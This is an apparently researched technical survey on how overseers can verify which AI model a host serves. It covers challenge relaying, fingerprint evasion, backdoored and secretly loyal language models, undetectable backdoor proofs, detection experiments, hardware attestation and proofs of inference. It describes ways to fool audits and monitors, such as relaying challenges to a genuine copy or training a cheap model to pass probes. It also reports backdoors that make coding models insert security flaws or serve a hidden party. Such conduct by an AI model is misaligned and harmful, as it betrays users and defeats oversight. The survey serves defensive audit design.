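In *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991) applied the idea to identity cards that answer cryptographic challenges. While a customer identifies herself at a dishonest shop, the shopkeeper's accomplice claims to be her at another counter. The accomplice radios that counter's challenges to the shop, the customer's card answers them, and the shopkeeper sends the answers back. The accomplice passes as the customer, although the card never reveals its key and every answer is genuine.

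Bengio and colleagues also explain that having both sides identify themselves doesn't help, because the conspirators can forward those messages too. They suggest enclosing the card in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, until the exchange is over. A cage around the host's building wouldn't help an overseer, because the host already has the genuine model and can keep it inside with the substitute. The host's position is closer to a variant they call terrorist fraud, in which the rightful owner of the identity willingly answers for the impostor.

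To relay challenges, the host has to keep a genuine copy of the model available and use it for every ordinary request that it mistakes for a challenge. With the simple rule in the proof above, that would be about 7% of ordinary traffic. The host may still keep most of its savings, and an intruder who wants to change the model's behaviour may not care about the added expense.

### Why timing the answer doesn't expose a relay

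The usual defence against relaying in cryptography is distance bounding, which *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) describes as the most popular countermeasure. The protocol of Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, works roughly as follows:

1. The party proving its identity commits to a string of k secret bits.
2. The verifier sends k random bits, one at a time. The other party immediately answers each one with 0 if it equals the next secret bit and 1 if it differs.
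3. The verifier times every answer.
4. The other party opens the commitment and signs a record of the exchange.

No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives t seconds after the challenge came from at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. For an answer that arrives within 100 nanoseconds, that is 15 metres. An impostor who consults a distant card will answer too late, so to answer in time he has to guess. The probability of guessing all k bits correctly is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

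This works because comparing two bits takes almost no time, so even a short detour causes a noticeable delay. A language model takes much longer to answer, and its response time varies by far more than a relay would add. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official endpoint for gpt-4o took between 2.67 and 121.84 seconds to answer mathematics problems, including retries after failed attempts. Forwarding a request within a data centre typically takes less than a millisecond.

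Lin and colleagues also tested ten resellers, and timing was a poor guide to which model was answering. A classifier attributed 98% of the official endpoint's answers to gpt-4o but only 62% of one reseller's, although that reseller's response times were almost as steady as the official ones. Another reseller's answers matched gpt-4o 93% of the time, but its response times varied much more and reached 211 seconds. The reseller with the lowest match rate, 47%, did have the most erratic timing. Server load, network conditions or a change of model could explain such variation, so Lin and colleagues treat timing only as supporting evidence.

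Speed doesn't identify a model either. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lets customers pay for up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same Claude model. Even perfect timing would only show how far away the genuine copy is, not which requests it handles.

### How many more challenges the overseer needs

As before, s is the share of requests that the host diverts, and d is the chance that a diverted challenge exposes the other model. If the host recognises a share r of the challenges and relays them, each challenge exposes the substitution with probability (1 − r)sd instead of sd. To keep the chance of missing the substitution to η, the overseer needs

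n = ln η / ln(1 − (1 − r)sd) ≈ (1 / (1 − r)) × (−ln η / sd).

The approximation holds when sd is small. The number of challenges therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − r). With s = 0.1, d = 0.5 and η = 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Challenges the host recognises | Challenges needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 59 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 90% | 598 |
| 99% | 5,990 |
| 100% | no number is enough |

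The real increase may be larger, because the formula treats recognition as unrelated to a challenge's sensitivity. In the image experiments, the classifier recognised 99.89% of IBSF challenges, which by the formula should have multiplied the number of challenges needed by about 900. But the share of changed answers fell by a factor of about 2,800, because the challenges the classifier missed were less sensitive than the rest.

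The formula also assumes that the genuine model never fails a challenge. If it fails 2% of the time, the overseer has to detect a smaller excess of failures over the same background rate when the host recognises some of the challenges. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the overseer in this example needs roughly 85 challenges if the host recognises none of them and 280 if it recognises half. That is more than three times as many, while the simple formula gives only twice as many.

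### Other models that give the same answers

A host doesn't need to recognise or relay challenges if its cheaper model gives the expected answers anyway. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) found that a host could cheaply train a weaker model to pass representative fingerprint tests, including tests that changed over time, while keeping it useful for ordinary work.

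The private questions that Ristea and Mavroudis propose can catch a host that has tuned its model only to the public ones. If the host has tuned the model to the private questions too, the overseer might see no difference, no matter how many it sends. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of probes can defeat a host that has optimised against that set, and that fingerprinting is better suited to detecting unintended changes.

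Perfect imitation is harder. Zhang, Li and Wang prove that, under certain conditions, a small add-on to a weaker model can't make it match a stronger one on every input, which is some reason to ask a wide range of questions. However, the proof compares a single layer's weight matrices, not the models' final answers, so an overseer can't use it to work out how many questions would reveal the difference.

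### Real tasks as challenges

An overseer can use ordinary requests as challenges to hide them from the host. If the challenges and the rest of the traffic come from the same distribution, D is zero, and no classifier can tell them apart by content better than by guessing.

This works well for detecting substitution, because two different models will usually answer a long, open-ended request differently. *API-TAIL*, for example, uses real chat conversations, along with code and mathematics problems. The approach is weaker against close relatives of the claimed model, and probably against light tampering, as in the image experiments.

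Published conversations may also become recognizable to the host once an audit has used them, because the host can obtain the same collection. Requests from the overseer's own work are safer. Choosing which requests to check only after they have been answered is also safer, but it requires cooperation from the host or its customers.

The host may still recognise a challenge with ordinary wording if the account sending it looks unusual. Ristea and Mavroudis advise sending the questions from varied locations, network addresses and accounts, with varied patterns of use. A company that already sends thousands of requests a day can hide its challenges among them at little cost. A regulator with no such traffic would have to create it or recruit real customers, which would probably cost far more than the challenges.

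### Fresh questions and larger samples

Regularly replacing private questions protects against a host that has learned the old ones, but gives less protection against one that has learned what kind of question to expect. In Zhang, Li and Wang's study, the hosts knew the type of question and the scoring method but not the particular questions, and their models still passed.

Zhang, Li and Wang argue that an auditor has to publish its method anyway for the result to be credible. A commitment weakens this argument, because the overseer can keep the method secret during the test and reveal it later. Once the method is revealed, the host knows it too, so the overseer would have to change the kind of question from time to time. Each new kind requires fresh reference answers and a new measurement of the false-alarm rate on honest hosts.

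Sending more questions is cheap by comparison. At the average price Bruckner paid for one-word answers, the 5,990 challenges needed at 99% recognition would cost about 63 cents. But a larger sample gives the host more examples to learn the pattern from, so r may rise with n. The overseer also can't measure r from the answers, because a relayed challenge looks the same as an honestly answered one.

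## Backdoors that secret challenges are unlikely to find

A host that diverts requests needs a second model. An attacker can avoid needing one by altering the genuine model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. The altered model answers nearly every challenge as the original would, so the host doesn't have to recognise or relay them.

Such a hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the trigger that switches it on can be a phrase, a string of random characters or a kind of situation. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that adds security flaws only when it recognises American software. The attacker could also require a second trigger, such as a particular company's name, so that the developer's tests don't set off the backdoor.

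A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a form in which the model needs no trigger and looks for opportunities by itself, which they expect to become possible in the near future. An overseer can't find this form by trying trigger phrases, and each harmful act may look like an ordinary mistake. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with a limited form of secret loyalty. Black-box tests mostly missed it, but checking the training data turned up poisoned examples.

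### A million challenges against one trigger

Suppose an attacker makes a trigger from four words, each drawn at random from a list of 1,024. There are

1,024⁴ = 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

possible triggers. If the overseer sends a million challenges, each containing a different four-word sequence from the same list, the chance that one of them contains the trigger is

10⁶ / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 1.1 million. To have an even chance, the overseer would have to try half the possible sequences. At the average price Bruckner paid for one-word answers, that would cost about $58 million.

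Longer challenges help somewhat. A text of 1,000 random words from the list contains 997 four-word sequences, so a million such texts would raise the chance of including a four-word trigger to about one in 1,100. But the attacker can cancel this gain by adding two words to the trigger, which multiplies the possibilities by about a million.

Keeping the challenges secret makes no difference here, because the attacker doesn't need to know them. But the calculation assumes that the trigger is random and that the overseer has no clues. An attacker who wants other people to set off the backdoor unknowingly has to choose a trigger they will type, which an overseer might guess.

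### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even a cleverer search may not improve these odds. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient search. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

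Honest training produces a classifier h, which answers 1 or −1. The dishonest company produces a classifier h̃ and a key bk. A procedure called Activate uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ = Activate(x; bk), for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for examiners who can only query the classifier (black-box) and for those who can also read its weights (white-box).

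The black-box result covers any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature of that message. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the original classifier's answer. To use the backdoor, the company puts a valid signature in the second part, and the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants.

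The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. Seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help, because each message needs its own signature. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide.

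The white-box result hides the backdoor even from an examiner who has all the weights and training data, but it covers far fewer models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called Random Fourier Features. The method draws the hidden weights g_i at random, leaves them fixed, and fits only the output weights w_i. The classifier is

h(x) = sign(Σ_i w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))),

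where ⟨g_i, x⟩ multiplies matching entries of g_i and x and adds up the results, and b_i is a random shift.

The company draws the g_i from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign. If the sum was 0.4, it becomes about −0.4, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. Finding the pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on such problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a similar backdoor for another kind of one-layer network, under a different assumption.

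The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who verified every training step would still miss the backdoor unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

### What the proofs leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box construction as a proof of concept. Developers normally go on to train all of a network's layers, and it is unknown whether the backdoor would survive this. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that in the Random Fourier Features construction someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor.

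Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Under these conditions, the distributions of honest and backdoored models differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, this bound is about 0.1, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power would correctly guess whether a model is backdoored at most about 55% of the time.

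However, this backdoor only lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. That might fool a system that matches images, but it wouldn't make an assistant write insecure code on command. Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss an earlier construction for language models. It depends on a method of scrambling programs that is still far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs.

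None of these results gives an attacker a practical way to hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model. They also concern backdoors that cryptographers designed to be undetectable, so we can learn little from them about how hard it is to find one that an attacker planted by fine-tuning.

An overseer who has a record of the approved model also has an easier task than the examiner in the white-box proof, who must decide whether a model is clean without a clean copy for comparison. The overseer only has to decide whether the model has changed, and two training runs with different random numbers produce visibly different weights. The signature backdoor is harder to catch. A hash of the weights would reveal it, but no canary would, because the backdoored model's outputs match the original's on every input that anyone without the key can find.

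A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) uses ideas related to random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer for one input from the answers for random ones. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a user wants the answer for 7 but fears that 7 is a trigger. The user picks a random number, say 20, asks the model about 27 and 20, gets 81 and 60, and subtracts to get 21, without ever sending the model 7. The proofs require the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, which open-ended conversation probably lacks.

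### Why a canary may still react

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples that contain the trigger. Fine-tuning slightly shifts many outputs, so log-probability tracking, B3IT or the canary inputs of Bai and colleagues may detect the change even if no test input contains the trigger.

The alarm doesn't show what the change was for. It also won't go off if the attacker altered the model before enrolment, or if the overseer receives only a finished model, with no clean earlier version to compare it with.

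An attacker can also try to change the model less. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows that changing a tiny fraction of the weights can insert a triggered response while leaving the outputs on a few reference prompts almost unchanged. Canary inputs that an overseer chose for their sensitivity might still reveal the change. They would detect nothing if the attacker left the weights alone and installed software that sends requests containing the trigger to another model.

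An attacker can also hide a backdoor in an authorised update, because the overseer expects the update to change the canary results. The overseer then has to find out whether the update does anything beyond its stated purpose.

### Reading a summary of the weight change

In November, Bulut (2026) tested a way to do this in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuning Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, 1,520 times. Of these updates, 1,424 were full fine-tunes, which trained all the weights in the model's main layers, and 96 were LoRA adapters. Most had no backdoor. The main backdoor changed the code the model wrote for web requests. When a task contained a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial", the code contacted an address ending in .invalid instead of the .test address in the task.

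A script subtracted the old weights from the new ones and calculated which tokens the difference affected most, without running any text through either model. It listed the results on a single page, in up to 80 rows. In one row for a backdoored model, the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes had this effect.

GPT-6 Astra then read the page, six example tasks and a brief describing what the update was supposed to change. It estimated the probability that the update did something else that mattered for security. Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

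For comparison, Bulut also ran the old and new models on the six example tasks, none of which contained the trigger, and listed the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely. GPT-6 Astra reviewed these lists in the same way. The table shows how many updates it flagged using each kind of page.

| Type of update | Summary of weight change | Comparison of outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tune with the main backdoor | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
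| Clean full fine-tune | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Adapter with the main backdoor | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapter | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

A reviewer who reads the weights doesn't need to guess the trigger, because the reviewer looks for the backdoor's effect. In all 40 detections, GPT-6 Astra correctly described the change of address. But a customer might legitimately ask a supplier to move its code to new addresses, and when the brief permitted the change, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 backdoored updates.

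The output comparison did at least as well, and much better on adapters. These adapters changed only the model's attention components, so one of the page's two tables was empty. The comparison also gives direct evidence that a backdoor can affect ordinary outputs, since "invalid" became more likely at the end of addresses even without the trigger. An overseer could use this method on a network service only if the service returned the necessary probabilities.

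Bulut designed the page around this backdoor, and it worked less well on most others. The review found 14 of the 16 updates that redirected requests elsewhere, 6 of the 15 that added an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed one character of an address. It found only 2 of the 16 harmful updates based on ideas from another AI model. A simple rule-based script reading the same pages also found 40 of the 47 main backdoors, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean updates.

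Even for the main backdoor, a flag would only justify further investigation. If one update in a hundred contained that backdoor, about 28% of the flagged full fine-tunes would be backdoored.

### Feeding a model its own answers

An overseer who has neither the model's weights nor an earlier version of it might get the model to produce the trigger for its own backdoor. Hasan and Hossain tested this in August 2026 in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, using a method they call self-feeding. They send the model an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", send its answer back as the next message, and repeat this for up to ten steps.

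Researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights to output the name of a type of attack in response to requests such as "show my login credentials". They started 20 chains on each backdoored model and 20 on its clean original. The chains exposed the backdoor in five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 chains on the backdoored models succeeded. Sending the same message ten times exposed the backdoor in one model.

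Two of the 120 chains on clean models raised false alarms. Both came from Llama 3.2, which mentioned surveillance in a harmless context, so the method wrongly flagged one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain found this from the same results, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

The method worked partly because 1,600 of the 2,000 training examples contained triggers. When a model received its own answer as a user's message, it was in effect writing the user's side of the conversation, and it tended to write something similar to a trigger. A chain that began with "What is Python?" reached a request for database credentials at the eighth step, which set off the backdoor at the ninth.

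Hasan and Hossain note that realistic attacks use triggers in only 1% to 3% of training examples, and they didn't test the method at those rates. Their backdoors also produced fixed labels that a program could recognise. Subtly insecure code would be much harder to spot, even if a chain reached the trigger.

### How much the evidence should reassure an overseer

On an optimistic reading, practical backdoors leave traces. The undetectable constructions don't carry over to ordinary language models, and backdoors planted by fine-tuning can affect outputs even when the trigger is absent. An attacker also has to get past every comparison the overseer makes. In a small trial on a model with a billion weights, Bulut's method found all nine backdoors and flagged none of 27 clean updates.

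On the pessimistic reading, these results come from easy cases. Neither Bulut nor Hasan and Hossain tested an attacker who knew the detection method. Such an attacker could keep adjusting the backdoor until it passed the published test. The models were also small compared with leading commercial ones, and the researchers knew what kind of harm to look for.

The optimistic reading seems better supported when someone alters a model after enrolment, because the overseer can look for any change. If an insider planted the backdoor during training, the overseer has to recognise a specific hidden behaviour without a clean model for comparison. The evidence for optimism is much weaker in that case, and the 2022 proofs give reason to doubt that any general test will detect such backdoors.

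### Protecting the model while developers build it

Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend measures that start during training. They want developers to record where each piece of data came from and every change to it, in storage that nobody can change without being detected. More than one person should have to approve changes to the data and the release of a model. Someone independent should then confirm that the released model matches the approved version. Signed weight files are useful for this check.

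They also recommend testing the model at every checkpoint, meaning each version saved during training. If a suspicious behaviour appears at one checkpoint but was absent from the previous one, investigators can concentrate on the data and settings used between the two. The records should also include the random numbers, since the white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues requires tampering only with those. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together.

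Filtering the training data is unlikely to be enough to prevent backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents, about 287,000 tokens, backdoored models with up to 13 billion weights. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to plant about 287 million tokens to get that many through, which is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. To check that nobody has sabotaged the filter, developers can at least plant known malicious samples and see whether it catches them.

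These measures are far from routine. Saving a full record at every training step would take enormous storage, and the weights change so often during training that there is no stable hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider the field underdeveloped. They also warn that senior executives can often override security controls, so a rule requiring two approvals offers little protection if both people answer to the executive who wants the change.

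## Hardware attestation and proofs of inference

The methods covered so far infer a model's identity from its behaviour. An overseer can instead ask the host for evidence that ties each answer to particular weights. This requires the host's cooperation, but it can detect changes that no set of questions would reveal.

### Signed weight files

The simplest such evidence is a signed hash. The developer hashes the approved weight file and signs the hash together with the model's name and version. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash and check the signature using the developer's public key.

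Any change to the weights gives a new hash, so a host that converts them to 8 bits needs the developer or overseer to approve and sign the new file.

The signature proves which model is answering only to someone who can see which file the server loads, because a remote overseer has to trust what the host says about that.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Cai and colleagues describe how to run a language model in one. With the fresh random number that attestation protocols normally use, the process works roughly as follows:

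1. The processor starts a virtual machine, meaning a complete operating system, in protected memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can both do this.
2. The hardware hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up files. The result is called a measurement. One of the start-up files contains a program that checks the rest of the disk, including the software that runs the model.
3. The virtual machine opens a protected channel to a graphics card with its own TEE, such as Nvidia's H100.
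4. The software hashes the weights and checks that the hash is the one registered for the model's name.
5. The software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
6. The overseer sends a new random number. The hardware signs a report containing this number, the measurement and a hash of the public key.
7. The overseer checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the measurement with the expected value. After that, the overseer accepts only answers that arrive over a connection secured by the key in the report, or that this key has signed.

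This is true challenge-response authentication, as with a bank card, because the secret keys are stored where the host is not supposed to be able to read them. The random number prevents the host from replaying a report it obtained before changing the model.

The last step, checking the key, prevents relaying, in which a host forwards the request for a report to a genuine server but answers questions with another model. The check protects only those who carry it out, so if the overseer checks the key and ordinary customers don't, the host can send customers to a different server. To protect customers, their software would have to check the key automatically on every connection.

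The overseer also has to know which measurement to expect. Cai and colleagues therefore say that the software running the model must be open source, although the weights can stay private. If the approval evaluation also runs in a TEE, an overseer who can't see a closed model's weights could record the hash of the weights during that evaluation and require the same hash later.

To measure the cost, Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 with and without the TEE.

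| Measure | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Delay to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

Commercial hosts serve many users at once and charge by the token, so the 3% loss probably matters most to them. However, that loss was measured on a small model running on a single card. Larger models run on several cards, and protecting the traffic between them could cause a larger loss.

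### Trusting the hardware

Attestation moves the overseer's trust from the host to the hardware maker, but the overseer still has to trust whoever can physically reach the machine, usually the host. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the H100's protection is meant to withstand.

Security researchers have extracted signing keys from protected processors through software flaws and by tapping the connection to memory. A host with such a key could sign a report for any software, and the report would look valid until the chip maker revoked the key. A reseller trying to save money is unlikely to try this, but a well-funded attacker with access to the data centre might.

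Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. A company that served its own models on chips it designed would be vouching for itself.

Running a model in a TEE, often called confidential inference, is possible today but not yet a routine way to prove a model's identity. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published what they called an early sketch of a design in which a security chip measures each stage of start-up, and a separate server releases decryption keys only if the measurements match. Tinfoil's system includes a commitment to the weights in the TEE's measurement, according to dcolley's *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026). Google DeepMind's trial with outside evaluators, described earlier, used similar hardware to keep prompts and weights private.

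Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in May 2026 that the key management needed for attestation at commercial scale did not yet exist for AI systems. According to noze, the evidence a company can usually show an auditor is a log. This is only the host's own account of what it ran, and Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't log requests and answers unless the customer turns logging on.

### Re-running recorded answers

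An overseer with a trusted copy of the weights can check answers after the host has given them. Checking can be faster than generating because a model writes one token at a time, while a checker already has the whole answer and can process its tokens in parallel. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a reasoning model with the help of untrusted computers. Checking their answers took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate them. The project could also check a random sample, without the computers' owners knowing in advance which answers would be chosen.

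If the overseer chooses which answers to re-check after the host has given them, the host can't recognise challenges in advance. If a host diverts 10% of requests and a re-check exposes every diverted answer, re-checking 29 randomly chosen answers is enough for a 95% chance of catching the host. This works only if the overseer gets the answers from customers or has another way to stop the host from leaving some out.

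The checker still has to allow for rounding differences between computers that run the correct model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing activations, the numbers that a model's layers calculate while producing an answer. Large activations vary less than small ones from one computer to another, so the host records only the 128 largest from the last layer, once every 32 tokens.

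Storing each activation and its position would take 6 bytes, or 768 bytes for all 128. TOPLOC instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients, which takes 258 bytes including one extra value needed for decoding. The checker recalculates the activations and compares them with the stored ones. The answer fails the check if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

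In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different graphics cards and with different software never produced more than 28 exponent mismatches. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125. They found no false alarms or missed changes. Recording the activations took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking took 81 milliseconds.

The TOPLOC paper predicts that smaller changes will be harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation was narrow, and light fine-tuning may not change the largest activations enough to be detected. A host could also let a cheap model write the answer, then run the genuine model over the finished text to get the right activations. TOPLOC would then confirm that the genuine model had processed the text, even though the cheap model wrote it.

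### Checking each choice of token

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, address this weakness by checking how the host chose each token. Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to every token's score and picking the highest total. If ℓ_i is token i's score, T the temperature and g_i the noise, the total is

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i.

The noise comes from a random-number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. If the host and the checker share the seed, the checker can work out which token the host should have picked. Token-DiFR, the version of the method that uses only tokens, scores the returned token t by its distance from the highest total:

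δ = max_i z_i − z_t.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.30 and 1.29. The totals are 2.30 and 2.29. An honest host might pick the second token because of rounding, and δ, the gap between the totals, would be only 0.01. If the noise were instead 0.30 and 0.10, the totals would be 2.30 and 1.10, and returning the second token would give δ = 1.20, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The checker caps very large values of δ, then averages over many tokens.

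Honest hosts returned the expected token more than 98% of the time. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit copies of the model from the original with an AUC above 0.999 using 300 tokens. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a host that stored its calculations from earlier text in 8 bits.

Results were worse for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the researchers allowed for different graphics cards. The simple average no longer reliably distinguished a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, although giving more weight to rare, large gaps restored good performance. A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit copies. Like TOPLOC, it can't confirm how the host chose the tokens.

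Token-DiFR adds no computation for the host, but the host has to accept a seed and disclose its sampling method. Sampling isn't random at temperature zero, so an overseer can run the check there without either, but a dishonest host could then use the genuine model only for those requests. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, which speeds up answers by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

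### Commitments to intermediate values

Re-running a large model requires expensive hardware. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets the checker do without such hardware by auditing only parts of the calculation. The host encodes the activations as values of a polynomial and sends the checker a short commitment to that polynomial. The checker then asks for the polynomial's value at a chosen point, and the host must prove that its reply matches the commitment.

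The proof uses a fact from school algebra. If f(a) = y, then f(X) − y is divisible by X − a, so there is a polynomial q for which

f(X) − y = q(X)(X − a).

For example, let f(X) = X² + 1 and a = 2. The correct value is 5, and f(X) − 5 = X² − 4 = (X + 2)(X − 2). If the host claimed 6, it would have to divide f(X) − 6 = X² − 5 by X − 2, which leaves a remainder. The checker tests the equation at one secret point, which is hidden inside the public parameters so that neither side knows it. The actual scheme uses polynomials in several variables, which are faster to compute for the large tables of numbers in a language model.

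This shows only that the host hasn't changed its claims since committing to them. The checker must also recompute some activations from their inputs and the published weights. Baser and colleagues choose the layers most likely to affect the output. A host that knew the choice could alter only the other layers and always avoid detection. When the researchers chose layers at random instead, a host that altered only those layers avoided detection about 20% of the time, but the share of output-changing alterations that went undetected rose from 4% to 11%.

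On Llama 2 13B, the host's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97% of the time needed to generate the answer, and the checker's work took 12 milliseconds without a graphics card. The method detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. Baser and colleagues designed several of these attacks to leave the last layer, which TOPLOC checks, almost unchanged.

They say the method does not prove the whole calculation correct. It can miss errors in layers the checker never selects. It also depends on a one-time setup that creates the secret point, and anyone who kept that point could forge proofs.

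### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference covers every step of the computation. The host publishes a commitment to the weights and later proves that those weights turn a given prompt into a given answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Checking such a proof can take much less computation than repeating the calculation, because a false equation between polynomials fails at almost every point. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the checker picks one of 2¹²⁴ possible points at random, the chance of missing the difference is at most 1,000/2¹²⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻³⁵. Practical systems turn the model's calculation into many such equations and combine the checks.

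Until recently, producing these proofs took far too long for routine use. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkPyTorch takes 150 seconds per token to prove inference by Llama 3 8B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama 2 7B. The paper's own method samples the calculation instead of proving all of it, and takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit and 12 milliseconds to check.

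In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved inference for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card in November. That is about 0.02 seconds per token for a model four times as large. The 135-megabyte proof cost 6.4 cents and took 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 2⁻¹⁰³.

Proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, so a host is unlikely to prove every answer. An overseer could instead demand proofs for a random sample of answers afterwards, as Guo and colleagues propose. The host would have to commit to the weights beforehand and save what it needs to reproduce whichever answers are chosen.

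Proofs also require exact arithmetic, so *Sable* replaces the usual calculation with one that uses only whole numbers. In a test on Wikipedia text, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, its accuracy on MMLU and a mathematics test stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original. A proof covers only the whole-number version, so the host has to serve that version and the overseer has to evaluate it before approving it.

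*Sable* is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models. Anthropic's FlashProve, also from November, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it proved about 111 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. By default, each proof checks just one token. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a host can cut an answer short without failing the check.

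FlashProve's weight commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit, but the design stores about 32 bytes of extra data per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

### Choosing between the methods

The best method depends largely on whether the overseer may see the weights.

| Method | What the host must do | What the checker needs or sees | Whom or what the overseer must trust |
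| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | Use protected hardware and public serving software | Measurement and weight hash | Chip maker and physical security |
| TOPLOC | Record activations | Weights, prompts, answers and some activations | The checker's copy of the weights |
| Token-DiFR | Share the seed and sampling method | Weights, prompts and answers | The checker's copy of the weights |
| TensorCommitments | Commit to activations and answer audits | Weights and selected activations | The one-time setup and the choice of layers |
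| *Sable* | Serve a whole-number model and prove answers | Prompt, answer and a proof that leaks some information | The cryptography and the checking program |
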